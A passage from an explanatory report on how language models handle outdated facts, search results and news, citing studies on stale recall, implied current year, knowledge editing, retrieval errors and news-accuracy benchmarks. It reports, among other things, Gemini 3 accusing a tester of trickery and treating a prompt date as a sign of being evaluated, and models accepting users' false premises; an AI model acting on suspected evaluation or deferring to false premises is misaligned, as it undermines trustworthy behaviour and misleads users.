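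The exact percentages are uncertain, because most come from a single run and repeated runs differed by up to 10 points. The evidence also covers only one reform in one language. But the gap between plain and dated questions is too large, and appears in models from too many companies, to be due to chance.

### Old names and invented names

Vietnamese provinces are few and well documented. On more obscure facts, models often give answers that were never true. Elbadry and colleagues measured how often this happens in six open models with 2 to 9 billion weights. They wrote 3,511 questions about 1,342 facts, such as who coaches a team or owns a company, and compared the models' answers with dated lists of correct answers from Wikidata.

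If the holder had changed since the model's cutoff, a wrong answer could be one of three kinds. In the first, the model names the person who held the post at its cutoff, as Llama 2 did with Wolf. In the second, which the researchers call stale recall, it names someone who had left before the cutoff. Llama 2 did this when it named Thomas Tuchel as the 2026 coach of the football club Paris Saint-Germain. In the third, confabulation, the model gives a name that appears nowhere in the list, such as Bilić as coach of NK Lokomotiva.

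| Model | Cutoff used | Holder at the cutoff | Earlier holder (stale recall) | No listed holder (confabulation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | September 2022 | 165 | 190 | 864 |
| Mistral-7B | September 2023 | 46 | 58 | 395 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | December 2023 | 81 | 76 | 332 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | June 2024 | 19 | 18 | 226 |
| Gemma-2-9B | June 2024 | 56 | 71 | 135 |
| Gemma-2-2B | June 2024 | 29 | 41 | 187 |

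Across the six models, about 72% of these wrong answers matched no listed holder. Some may be real holders whom Wikidata omits or spells differently. But when a post has a new holder, small models seem to invent a name more often than they repeat an old one. In Gemma-2-9B, the largest of the six, invented and old names were about equally common. Frontier models store far more facts, so outdated answers probably make up a larger share of their errors.

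Elbadry and colleagues then trained probes on the models' internal representations at the start of each answer. One probe distinguished stale recall from confabulation with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99. The 0.89 is for Qwen and is very imprecise, because Qwen gave only 18 such stale answers. Another probe predicted whether a fact had changed since the model's cutoff, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.93 on facts outside the probe's training data. This probe gave lower scores to outdated answers when the fact had not changed since the cutoff, so it was detecting more than old names.

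This result looks impossible at first, because the weights can't contain news from after the cutoff. But they can contain clues that a change is likely, such as how often a post changes hands. To see how far this clue alone would go, the researchers used a formula that needs no access to the model:

s = 1 − exp(−ρ × t)

Here ρ is the number of changes per year before the cutoff, and t is the number of years since the cutoff. For a team that has changed coach every two years, ρ is 0.5, so three years after the cutoff s is 1 − exp(−1.5), or about 0.78. For a governorship that changes every eight years, s is about 0.31 after the same three years.

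The formula reached an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.91 for the probe on the same questions. The internal signal therefore seems to include more than the rate of turnover, but it isn't clear what else it includes.

The researchers also compared pairs of models on posts whose holder changed between the two models' cutoffs. The probe for the model with older data gave the higher score at least 97.5% of the time. This looks like strong evidence that the signal depends on what each model has learned, but one pair was tested on 985 questions, more than the fifth of the dataset reserved for testing, so some of those questions had probably also been used to train the probes.

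### Why confidence gives no warning

Most methods of detecting false answers rely on signs that a model is unsure. Elbadry and colleagues tested semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning, and ten other methods based on uncertainty, consistency or correctness. The methods' average AUROCs for detecting changed facts were between 0.49 and 0.56, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

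These methods fail because the model learned the old fact well. For eight years, many articles named Wolf as governor, and the model's weights did not change when he left office. The model can therefore repeat his name as consistently as it gives a correct answer. In the experiments, the models were more certain of 31% of their stale-recall answers than of a typical correct answer.

The subject of a question can be a better sign that the answer is outdated than the model's confidence. In a simulation, the researchers could check only 20% of the answers against Wikidata. The table shows the share of outdated facts they would have caught with each method of choosing which answers to check.

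| How to choose the answers to check | Outdated facts caught |
|---|---|
| At random | 20% |
| Semantic entropy | 24% |
| Uncertainty about the first token | 45% |
| Turnover formula | 49% |
| Probe for changed facts | 63% |

First-token uncertainty did surprisingly well, given that its AUROC in the main test was only 0.53, but the formula did slightly better. Readers can apply the same idea without software by checking an answer about a football coach sooner than one about a head of state who has just begun a long term.

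### What year a model takes it to be

A model has no clock. van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured the year that models assume in two ways. They asked for the current year directly, and they also inferred it from grammar. After "In 1960 there", the next word should be "was". The researchers changed the year and recorded when the present and future tenses became more probable than the past:

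implied year = first year y for which p(past | y) < p(present or future | y)

In 13 pretrained models, the implied current year differed from the training cutoff year by 0.85 years on average. A model with data up to 2023 will therefore tend to write about 2025 as the future, even when someone uses it in 2026.

Telling a model the current year affects the year it gives more than the verb tenses it uses. Researchers fine-tuned a small version of OLMo 2, an open model, with the current year in its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions. They then tried 351 different years in the prompt. The model gave the right year 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses matched that year only 1.7% of the time. Some larger models adapted better, including Qwen3.5-27B, whose tenses matched for 53% of the years.

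Many chat services put today's date in the system prompt, where users don't see it. Phan and Nguyen found that this works poorly for getting current facts. With the date there and thinking off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province for 68 to 100% of the places. Putting "as of" and the date in the question cut this share by 74 percentage points for GPT-6. With the date in the question and thinking on, seven of eight models never gave only the old province. A date in the system prompt may give the model the current day without indicating that the question is about that day.

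Muse-Glimmer responded more to a date in its instructions. It scored 55% on the plain questions when its software automatically inserted a date, and 9% without one. Tools that supply the date did not help much either. With thinking off, five of six models never used such a tool unless told to, and when the researchers supplied the tool's result anyway, at least 69% of answers still gave only the old province.

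Giving a model a date can change its answers even when the question does not depend on time. Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Dating the Model*, gave nine open models every date in 2024 and tested them on such questions. Between a model's best and worst dates, accuracy differed by up to 6 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 14 on mathematics problems. No date was consistently better. These are differences between extremes, so they exaggerate the usual effect. Rewording the system prompt had a similar effect on the one model used for that test. The gains in the Vietnamese tests were much larger, so they need another explanation.

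### When a model doubts the news

A model may also treat true reports from after its cutoff as fiction. Google's Gemini 3, released in November 2025, had pretraining data only through 2024. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tested it without internet access, it answered that the date was wrong and that he was tricking it. Once it could search, it answered that the date was correct. Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025) reports that the test took place the day before the model's release.

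Search does not always remove a model's doubt about the date. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* describes a February 2026 exchange in which Gemini 3 Pro was asked who led the US Department of War. It correctly named Pete Hegseth, but in its thinking, it described search results from 2026 as a sign of "alternate reality or satire". In reply to another question, it took the date in its prompt as evidence that somebody was testing it. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes a similar case, in which the model treated a non-fiction newsletter as a story set in 2025. These are individual users' accounts of one model, and *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* reports that the model's final answers were nearly always reasonable.

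Doubt about events reported in 2026 is understandable in a model whose training data end in 2024, because most of what those data contain about 2026 is forecasts and fiction. The doubt becomes more serious when it appears in the model's answer. US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. Hours later, ChatGPT answered the magazine *Wired* with "That didn't happen." Perplexity, an AI search service, gave an answer suggesting that such claims came from misinformation, according to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). Marcus notes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's assistant did not make this mistake.

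The version of ChatGPT that *Wired* used had a cutoff of September 2024, so it had no basis for denying the event. From its training alone, it could not distinguish an event that never happened from one that happened too late to be in the data. A denial is worse than an ordinary stale answer because it contradicts readers who have the facts right. When CJR's researchers asked the same question two days later, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly.

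### Changing facts in the weights

Developers can try to correct outdated facts without building a new model, for example by training the existing one further on newer text (continued training). This can overwrite older facts, but in experiments by Kaplan and colleagues, penalizing the model for drifting from its earlier predictions prevented most of the loss.

The amount and kind of training also seem to matter. OLMo 2's developers pretrained it in two stages, the second on a smaller set of carefully chosen text. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that during the second stage the implied year rose from 2021 to 2023 in the smaller model and from 2022 to 2024 in the larger one. When they instead fine-tuned the smaller model on conversations with altered dates, it readily stated the new year, but the implied year matched the target in only one of eight trials.

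Knowledge editing changes a few of the weights directly. It builds on the finding that feed-forward layers add information about a subject at the last token of its name. ROME, a method from 2022, treats part of one such layer as a table that turns an input k, representing the subject, into an output v, representing what the model recalls about it. The method first finds a v that makes the model give the new answer. It then makes a small change Δ to the layer's weights W so that

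(W + Δ)k = v

while disturbing the outputs for other inputs as little as possible. A later method, MEMIT, edits many facts at once and spreads the changes over several layers.

Van Adrichem and colleagues used ROME to change the year that the small OLMo 2 model states, and MEMIT to change the year its verb tenses imply. The table compares the results with those of the other methods for two of the eight target years. Each cell gives the stated year, followed by the implied year.

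| Method | Target 2008 | Target 2058 |
|---|---|---|
| Year in the system prompt | 2008 / 2020 | 2058 / 2030 |
| Fine-tuning on altered dates | 2008 / 2020 | 2058 / 2050 |
| Editing the stated year | 2008 / 2022 | 2058 / 2022 |
| Editing the verb tenses | 2023 / 2005 | 2023 / 2060 |

Each edit changed its target and little else. After the first edit, the model gave the year as 2058 but still wrote about 2030 in the future tense. Edits to ordinary facts in larger models may carry over better to related facts, because this model had only about a billion weights and unusually many other facts depend on the current year.

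Models that learn of a change through ordinary training do not always apply it to related facts either. GPT-6 and Fable 5.1 correctly named, without any hint, the successor of each of the 29 Vietnamese provinces that had been merged into others. But when asked about a ward in one of those former provinces, they gave the new province alone in at most 11% of cases.

This helps explain why developers mostly train new models or rely on search instead of editing individual facts. Someone has to notice that a fact has changed before editing it, and the Vietnamese reform alone would have required thousands of edits, each of which had to work however the question was worded. A new model can take in many changes at once and improve in other ways, and the leading laboratories release one every few months anyway.

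Between releases, giving a model newer text is easier than changing its weights. Seven small models that had not learned about the Vietnamese reform answered only about a third of Phan and Nguyen's questions correctly from memory. On a sample of the questions, they got 71 to 98% right when the context window included a passage about the new map. But when it included comparable passages about the old and new maps, 14 to 30% of their answers were out of date.

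## What changes when a model searches and reads sources

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots in February 2026 on news that the BBC had published the same day, using five-option questions on which random guessing would score 20%. On the questions about the United States and Canada, the leading models chose the right option 89 to 97% of the time with web search and 51 to 61% without it. Search helps with events after a model's cutoff, but it also makes new errors possible, because the model can repeat false claims from a web page or answer from an article about something slightly different.

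### From question to answer

Retrieval-augmented generation can go wrong at each step. The assistant decides whether to search and writes a query, the search engine ranks the pages, and the model reads the passages and weighs them against what it learned in training.

BM25, an older method for ranking search results, scores a page by the query words it contains and gives rare words more weight. Dense retrieval turns the query and the page into lists of numbers and scores the page by their dot product, so a page can rank highly without sharing any words with the query. Commercial search engines combine many more signals, and their operators publish few details.

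A simplified formula separates finding the right page from reading it:

accuracy = r × a₁ + (1 − r) × a₀

Here r is how often the search finds a page with the answer, a₁ is the model's accuracy when it does, and a₀ is its accuracy when it doesn't. Once a model reads well, better search raises accuracy more than better reading does. For example, if r is 90%, a₁ is 98% and a₀ is 50%, overall accuracy is 93.2%. Perfect reading (a₁ = 100%) would raise it to 95%, while halving the number of failed searches (r = 95%) would raise it to 95.6%.

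The errors in the BBC test fit this picture. Suzgun and colleagues had three language models sort all 1,497 of them by cause.

| Step | What went wrong | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Finding pages | The search returned nothing relevant enough | 39% |
| Choosing a page | The model used a page on the same topic with different details | 33% |
| Reading | The model took the wrong name, date, figure or qualifier from the page | 11% |
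| Weighing against memory | The model replaced the evidence with its own belief or reasoning | 8% |
| Answering | The model had the right information but gave an answer that software could not score | 9% |

All three models agreed on only 55% of the errors, so the smaller shares are rough. Some answers counted as errors may also be correct. One Hindi article gave the Indian share of the world's merchant sailors as 7%, while English-language sources give 10 to 12%. A model that answered from the English sources was marked wrong, regardless of which figure is more accurate.

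### Where each step fails

An assistant can give a wrong answer because it didn't search. This is probably why ChatGPT denied that US forces had captured Maduro. Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) measured the problem in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, using a model with 1.7 billion weights that could either search Wikipedia or answer directly. The model ran a search on only 41% of the questions from Natural Questions, and 21.5% of its answers had no support in retrieved text.

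Outsiders can't see this decision in a commercial product, but they can see whether an answer cites sources. For *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), Agnoli, Barna and colleagues sent 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and collected 3,481 AI Overviews, the generated summaries above the ordinary results. Of these, 327 cited no sources. The share without sources was 6% for questions the researchers classed as low risk and 18% for high-risk ones, where a poor answer could, for example, delay emergency care. Google's model may have written the unsourced summaries from memory, but nobody outside the company can confirm this.

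A mistake in the user's question can carry over into the search. Suzgun and colleagues changed one detail in each of 100 questions about real news. In one, they asked what share of Project 2025's policies the White House had begun or completed "according to the Heritage Foundation", but the article credited the 53% figure to another organisation. The models had scored 88 to 96% on the unaltered questions.

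| Model | Noticed the false detail | Chose the right option |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | about 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

The researchers suggest that models accept the user's version of events and then look for information that fits it. The scores in the right-hand column probably overstate the damage. Apparently only "Insufficient information to answer" earned credit, so a model that pointed out the wrong organisation and still chose 53% would get none, even though its reply would serve a user well. That could explain how Claude noticed 78% of the false details and still got most of the questions wrong. GPT-5 is harder to excuse because it missed nearly two-thirds of them.

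Search results also depend on the language of the question. All six chatbots did worst in Hindi, averaging 79%, compared with 89 to 91% in the other five languages. For Hindi questions, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. The researchers sent every question from servers in the United States, which may have pushed English pages up the rankings. The BBC's Hindi service also covers more local news, which is harder to find in any language, but Hindi still came last when questions on the same topic were compared.

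A publisher may not allow AI companies to copy a page, even if it ranks well in search results. The BBC restricts automated copying of its site and has threatened legal action against companies that ignore the restriction. Grok 4 attributed 28.5% of its answers to the BBC, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet attributed none. The models that avoided the BBC mostly found the same facts in other sources.

Reading the page is now the most reliable step. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) split 7,491 Overviews into 98,020 claims and had a language model compare each with the full text of the cited pages. Only 2.7% of the claims contradicted a cited page. One was that the Artemis II mission would orbit the Moon, when the source described a loop around it without entering orbit. Claims that the cited pages don't mention were more common, and the section on citations covers those.

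The last step, writing the answer, is harder than multiple-choice scores suggest. When Suzgun and colleagues removed the answer options from one day's questions, average accuracy fell from 87% to about 71%. The weakest model dropped 22 percentage points and the strongest 11 to 13.

### When a page and the model's memory disagree

A model with a page in its context window can follow the page or its memory, and either may be wrong. In 2024, Kevin Wu and colleagues altered figures such as drug doses and Olympic records in documents, then gave the documents to six models, including GPT-4o. When a model had answered correctly from memory, it still switched to the false figure more than 60% of the time. Models switched less often when the false figure was far from the truth, and more often when they had given their own answer a low probability.

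What a model learned in training therefore gives it some protection against pages that make absurd claims, but little against plausible claims on subjects it knows poorly, which make up most false news.

The opposite error, ignoring a true page, made up 21% of Gemini 3 Pro's mistakes in the BBC test and 6 to 10% of the other models'. As described in an earlier section, Gemini 3 Pro also treated true search results from 2026 as satire. But a model isn't always wrong to override a page. When a BBC article gave a border's length as 2,500 miles, some models answered with the standard figure of 4,096 km and were marked wrong.

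NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, regularly checks how often chatbots repeat false claims circulating online. NewsGuard (2025) found that ten chatbots did so 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. In one example from Euronews (2025), six chatbots repeated as fact a fabricated report that the leader of Moldova's parliament had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. Several of them linked to sites in the Pravda network, which spreads Russian propaganda.

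The share of false answers rose from 18 to 35%, but the chatbots were also answering more questions. According to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*, they gave no answer to 31% of the questions in 2024 and answered all of them in 2025, once they could search the live web. If all the remaining answers rejected the false claim, the share of good answers rose from 51 to 65%, and the gap between good and false answers barely changed, from 33 to 30 percentage points. Slightly more than half of the answers that search added were wrong.

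Later results are somewhat better. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) puts the rate for 11 chatbots in January 2026 at just over 28%. In July, NewsGuard and the US broadcaster NPR put 30 questions, based on 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran, to six chatbots with web access. An answer passed only if it rejected the falsehood at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that about three-quarters of the answers passed.

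NPR also tested four ordinary search engines, a comparison few such studies make. The search engines left false stories completely unchallenged more often than the chatbots did. The scoring favored the search engines, because a first page of results passed if it had at least one relevant link that didn't repeat the falsehood, even though a reader might never click on it. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the links below them. Google's summaries rejected the false story most of the time, while Microsoft Bing's usually failed to. The test used only 15 stories, so small differences between products mean little.

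Newer chatbots sometimes examine where a claim comes from. When asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT answered that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. NewsGuard reported that DeepSeek, asked a similar question in Mandarin, cited the Russian state outlet Sputnik and repeated the claim that more than a third of the population had signed. The digital literacy expert Mike Caulfield told NPR that asking a chatbot to look at the evidence again usually improves the answer.

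### When the retrieved text lacks the answer

A search often returns pages that are relevant but don't answer the question. *Sufficient Context*, published by Hailey Joren and colleagues in 2025, distinguishes these cases from ones where the model misreads the text. The retrieved text is sufficient if somebody could give a plausible answer from it alone. Judging this doesn't require knowing the right answer, so a developer can do it for new questions while a system is running. The researchers had Gemini 1.5 Pro judge sufficiency, and its judgments matched people's on 93% of 115 difficult examples.

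Large models of the time, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did well when the text contained enough information to answer the question. When it didn't, they often answered wrongly instead of declining to answer. They still answered correctly in 35 to 62% of these cases, depending on the model and test, because they could fill a gap from memory or guess correctly.

A model can give more wrong answers when it reads documents that don't answer the question than when it reads none. Google's small Gemma model answered 10% of questions wrongly without documents, since it mostly declined to answer, but 66% wrongly with insufficient documents. Having documents seems to have made the model more likely to answer.

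If a model declined whenever the text was insufficient, it would lose the answers it gets right from memory. Joren and colleagues instead used both the sufficiency judgment and the model's confidence to decide when it should answer. This raised the share of correct answers among those the models gave by 2 to 10%, a modest gain for an extra check on every question.

### Training a model without the facts

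In July 2026, Cohen and colleagues tried a more radical way to prevent memory from interfering with reading. They trained a model to have hardly any factual memory by replacing the names of people, places and organisations in its training text with placeholders such as PERSON184. Each name kept the same placeholder throughout a document. The model could still learn grammar, reasoning and how people and events relate, but not who did what. When the model is used, software replaces the names in the question and the documents in the same way, then restores them in the answer.

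The researchers trained pairs of models, one on the original text and one on the anonymised text. The models had 135 million to 3 billion weights and were trained on up to 20 billion tokens. Training on anonymised text reduced factual recall, as intended. Without documents, the largest ordinary model answered 40% of the questions in one collection correctly, and its "knowledgeless" counterpart answered 4%.

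The order reversed when the 1.7-billion-weight models had passages from a BM25 search of Wikipedia. The knowledgeless model answered 45% of Natural Questions correctly, compared with 36% for the ordinary one, and abstained on 19% of the questions, compared with 11%. In the experiment where the models chose whether to search, the knowledgeless model searched more often, for 56% of questions, and its rate of unsupported answers was 13%, compared with 21.5% for the ordinary model. Its advantage on F1, a score out of 100 that balances missed answers against false ones, was larger when the search missed the needed passage (62.7 against 54.3) than when the search found it (89.4 against 86.1).

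The knowledgeless models were also better calibrated. The researchers took the probability of the first token of an answer as the model's confidence. For the expected calibration error, they sorted answers into groups by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (nᵦ/N) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

where nᵦ is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. The Brier score averages RLCR's penalty for misplaced confidence, (q − c)², over all answers. Lower is better for both, and higher is better for AUROC. Each cell gives the ordinary model's result, then the knowledgeless model's.

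| Training tokens | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 billion | 0.128 / 0.091 | 0.214 / 0.187 | 0.742 / 0.781 |
| 10 billion | 0.115 / 0.083 | 0.205 / 0.179 | 0.756 / 0.795 |
| 20 billion | 0.104 / 0.076 | 0.198 / 0.171 | 0.768 / 0.806 |

The improvement is consistent, but part of it may come from how it was measured. A placeholder is a single token, so its probability covers the whole answer, while the first token of an ordinary name covers only part of it. The probability of "John", for example, is weak evidence of whether the model has identified the right person. Placeholders also label each name as a person or a place, which makes it easier to pick an answer of the right type.

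The models are tiny by current standards, and the researchers fine-tuned them separately for each test, so it is unclear whether a large assistant would gain as much. A knowledgeless model would also have no memory to check a false page against. Wu and colleagues' experiments suggest that this would matter, because models used what they knew to reject the least believable figures. Suppressing memory probably suits a system that answers from a trusted collection, such as a company's manuals, better than one that reads the open web.

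### Comparing answers with and without search

One part of Google's FACTS suite tests models' memory, and another, FACTS Search, lets them use a web search tool. Hacks/Hackers lists the accuracy of three leading models from December 2025 on both parts.

| Model | From memory | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76% | 84% |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 78% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 31% | 73% |

The two parts use different questions, so the gain in each row doesn't measure the effect of search. The change in the gap between models is more informative. The gap between Gemini and Claude is 46 points from memory, partly because Claude models decline to answer so often, but only 11 points with search. A model that knows less, or declines more often, is at much less of a disadvantage when it can look things up.

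SimpleQA allows a closer comparison because two groups used all 4,326 of its questions in February 2026. In the experiment by Kalai and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro answered 71% correctly from memory and about 28% wrongly. The AI company Oumi put the same questions to Google Search for the *New York Times*. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that the AI Overviews, which by then used Gemini 3, were correct 91% of the time. Search seems to have removed at least two-thirds of the wrong answers. The comparison is inexact because Google uses a customised Gemini for Overviews and the two groups graded differently. SimpleQA's answers are also public, so a search might find the answer key.

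Google told The Deep View that the Oumi study "has serious holes" (*Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, 2026). It objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers, that one AI model graded another, and that the questions don't resemble real searches. The first objection has some force, because if a few per cent of the reference answers are wrong, the true accuracy is higher than 91%. Accuracy on real searches could be higher or lower than on SimpleQA, because real searches include easier questions but also vaguer ones and ones with false premises.

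Search helps less when the answer calls for judgment. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* summarises a study in which models rated political claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had already assessed. Answering from memory, the models scored only about 0.1 to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives every truth rating equal weight. Thinking added little and built-in web search was not enough, but carefully selected evidence improved the results. The main difficulty seems to have been finding the right page.

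### How deployed assistants handle the news

In December 2024, 45 BBC journalists graded four assistants' answers to 100 questions about the news. They found significant problems in 51% of the answers, according to The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study*. The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC ran a larger study in mid-2025, in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters graded about 3,000 answers from the free versions of the same assistants. About 45% of the answers had a significant problem of some kind, and about 20% had a significant problem with accuracy. Bad or missing sources accounted for much of the rest. Gemini had sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 15 to 24% for the other assistants, according to Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025).

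A May 2026 test counts factual errors separately. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports that about 30% of answers contained at least one verifiable error, such as a wrong date or number. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) adds that the test had more than 3,100 questions and that nearly 36% of answers about elections contained an error. Forum AI graded the answers with AI judges it had adjusted to match human experts.

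| Test | Date | What counted as a failure | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBU and BBC | Mid-2025 | A significant problem of accuracy, sourcing or another kind | Perplexity 30%, ChatGPT 36%, Copilot 37%, Gemini 76% |
| Suzgun and colleagues | February 2026 | The wrong option out of five | Gemini 3 Flash 4%, Grok 4 5%, Gemini 3 Pro 6%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 10%, GPT-5 15%, GPT-4o mini 31% |
| Forum AI | Published May 2026 | At least one factual error in the answer | ChatGPT 9%, Gemini 25%, Claude 41%, Grok 43% |
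| NPR | July 2026 | A false story not clearly rejected | About 25% on average |

Grok came second in the BBC-based test and last in Forum AI's, while ChatGPT came first in Forum AI's and behind every other current model in the BBC-based one. Different versions may explain some of this, because Forum AI and NPR give results by product and not by model. The tests also measure different things. Suzgun and colleagues asked for one detail from a fresh article, which depends on finding that article or one like it. Forum AI looked for any error in a whole answer, so a chatbot that writes more has more chances to fail. Neither ranking shows which assistant is most accurate in general.

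Only NPR's test includes a comparison with ordinary search. Suzgun and colleagues wanted people to answer the same questions but couldn't arrange it in time, and in the other two tests people either acted as graders or provided a standard for the graders. These tests therefore don't show how many errors a person would make after spending the same few seconds on a search page.

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks. They graded the answers to 22 of these questions by hand, comparing them with their own answers and looking at factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* says there were five models, and TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*,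 apparently about the same report, lists Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok.

Many of the answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions, such as those on voter ID and asylum support. The models sometimes gave an old policy or figure as current. Several also gave rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied to all of it. These mistakes resemble the "different page on the same topic" errors in the BBC test, since the page a model used may have been correct for England.

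Full Fact (2026) had reported worse results in August, when it asked models about fake images and false claims then circulating online. Several models repeated misinformation, both before and after the charity published its corrections. The two results are compatible because voter ID has years of official guidance and fact checks to find, while a new fake image may have one correction and thousands of copies. Work by Morgan Wack, a researcher quoted by NPR, also suggests that assistants err more often when dubious sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

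### Google's AI Overviews

People choose to use a chatbot, but Google shows AI Overviews to anyone who searches. Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending US searches in March and April 2026, and 13.7% produced an Overview. Among searches that began like a question, 64.7% did.

They also compared the cited sites with the other results on the same page, using a credibility score from 0 to 1 based on expert and public ratings. The sites in Overviews averaged 0.73 and the ordinary results 0.61. Agnoli and colleagues found nearly the opposite for health. The pages that Overviews cited scored lower than the top five ordinary results on four of six criteria, such as naming a qualified author. Overviews relied more on commercial publishers such as WebMD and Healthline and less on hospitals and government bodies.

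Both findings may be right. Half of the trending searches were about sports, where the ordinary results include many social media pages. Google has long ranked health pages by especially strict rules, so Overviews have a harder standard to match on health searches. The studies also used different measures. Xu and colleagues scored each site's reputation, but could find scores for only 60% of the cited links and 49% of the ordinary ones. Agnoli and colleagues used software to check each page for features such as dates and references, which a trustworthy page can lack.

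Agnoli and colleagues then graded the Overviews against the physicians' criteria in HealthBench, using GPT-4.1 as the grader. The Overviews earned 54% of the accuracy points but only 22% of the completeness points. Where physicians had listed a specific false or harmful claim to avoid, 22% of the Overviews contained it.

The Overviews scored low for completeness partly because they are short, averaging 283 words, while physicians had written a median of 12 criteria per question. Those criteria were also meant for a chatbot that could ask the patient for details. The 22% for harmful claims is harder to excuse. But the researchers didn't grade the ordinary search results the same way, so the study can't show whether a patient would have been better off reading those.

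### Legal research tools

Specialist products search a controlled collection, which should remove the problem of unreliable pages. Some legal publishers advertised their tools as free of hallucinations, and Varun Magesh and colleagues tested that claim in 2024 with about 200 questions. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it was false or cited a source that didn't support it. This definition is broader than the one used here. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated in about 17% of answers, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research in about 33%, and GPT-4 without search in 43%.

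The tools were better than GPT-4 alone but far worse than advertised. Retrieval is difficult in law because a case that matches the words of a question may come from the wrong jurisdiction or have been overruled. The study had no human baseline.

In October 2025, the testing company Vals AI compared lawyers with AI tools on 200 US legal research questions. Lawyers working without AI averaged 69%, while three specialist legal tools and ChatGPT scored between 74 and 78%. ChatGPT, using web search, did nearly as well as the specialist tools. The test didn't include Lexis or Westlaw, so it doesn't show how much their products have improved since 2024.

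### Do results about older products still matter?

Companies often respond to such studies by saying that the product has changed, which is a fair point about error rates. Replacing Gemini 2 with Gemini 3 raised the accuracy of AI Overviews on SimpleQA from 85% to 91% in about four months. On an earlier test with weekly news questions, the best systems scored roughly 60% in 2022 and just over 80% in 2024. The best models tested by Suzgun and colleagues reached 95% on questions about same-day news. The EBU's 45% comes from free products in mid-2025 and mostly doesn't measure false statements, so it isn't the error rate of assistants in December 2026.

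Individual corrections are weaker evidence of progress. After NPR sent Microsoft the searches that had failed, Bing stopped showing AI summaries for them. That fixed those searches, but it doesn't show that Bing would handle the next false story better.

Error rates seem to change faster than the causes of the errors. A stronger model can write better queries and judge sources more carefully, but it can't read an article that its developer has no right to copy, or a correction that nobody has written yet. Studies by Full Fact and by Agnoli and colleagues found outdated rules and poor sources in 2026 products, well after upgrades had raised accuracy on short factual questions. Many people also don't use the newest model. In the same two weeks of February 2026, GPT-5 got 15% of the news questions wrong and the older, smaller GPT-4o mini got 31% wrong, both with search switched on.

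## How well models summarise and combine many sources

Answering a question often requires combining several sources. To find out whether a treatment works, or what a set of contracts commits a company to, someone has to decide which points matter, keep their qualifications, judge which sources deserve more weight, work out why they disagree, and draw a conclusion that none of them states. In tests from late 2026, the leading models got most individual points right but rarely produced a document that met every requirement.

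### How accurate sentences can mislead

Suppose three studies have tested a sleep supplement. (The example is invented.)

| Study | People | Comparison | Time to fall asleep | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | None | 20 minutes shorter after a month | – |
| Second | 50 | Placebo | 12 minutes shorter than with placebo | 6 minutes |
| Third | 1,250, all over 60 | Placebo | 1 minute shorter than with placebo | 1.2 minutes |

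The standard error indicates how much a result could vary by chance.

A model might summarise the studies like this: "Three studies have tested the supplement. In the first, participants fell asleep 20 minutes sooner after a month. In the second, they fell asleep 12 minutes sooner than people who took a placebo. The third found a smaller difference." Every sentence is true, but most readers would conclude that the supplement helps people fall asleep about ten minutes sooner, which is close to the simple average of the three results, 11 minutes.

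The first study deserves little weight. It had no comparison group, and people tend to join a sleep study when they are sleeping unusually badly, so many of them would have improved anyway. The third deserves far more weight than the second because it is 25 times as large. A standard way to combine the two trials is to weight each result by one over the square of its standard error:

(12/6² + 1/1.2²) / (1/6² + 1/1.2²) ≈ 1.4 minutes

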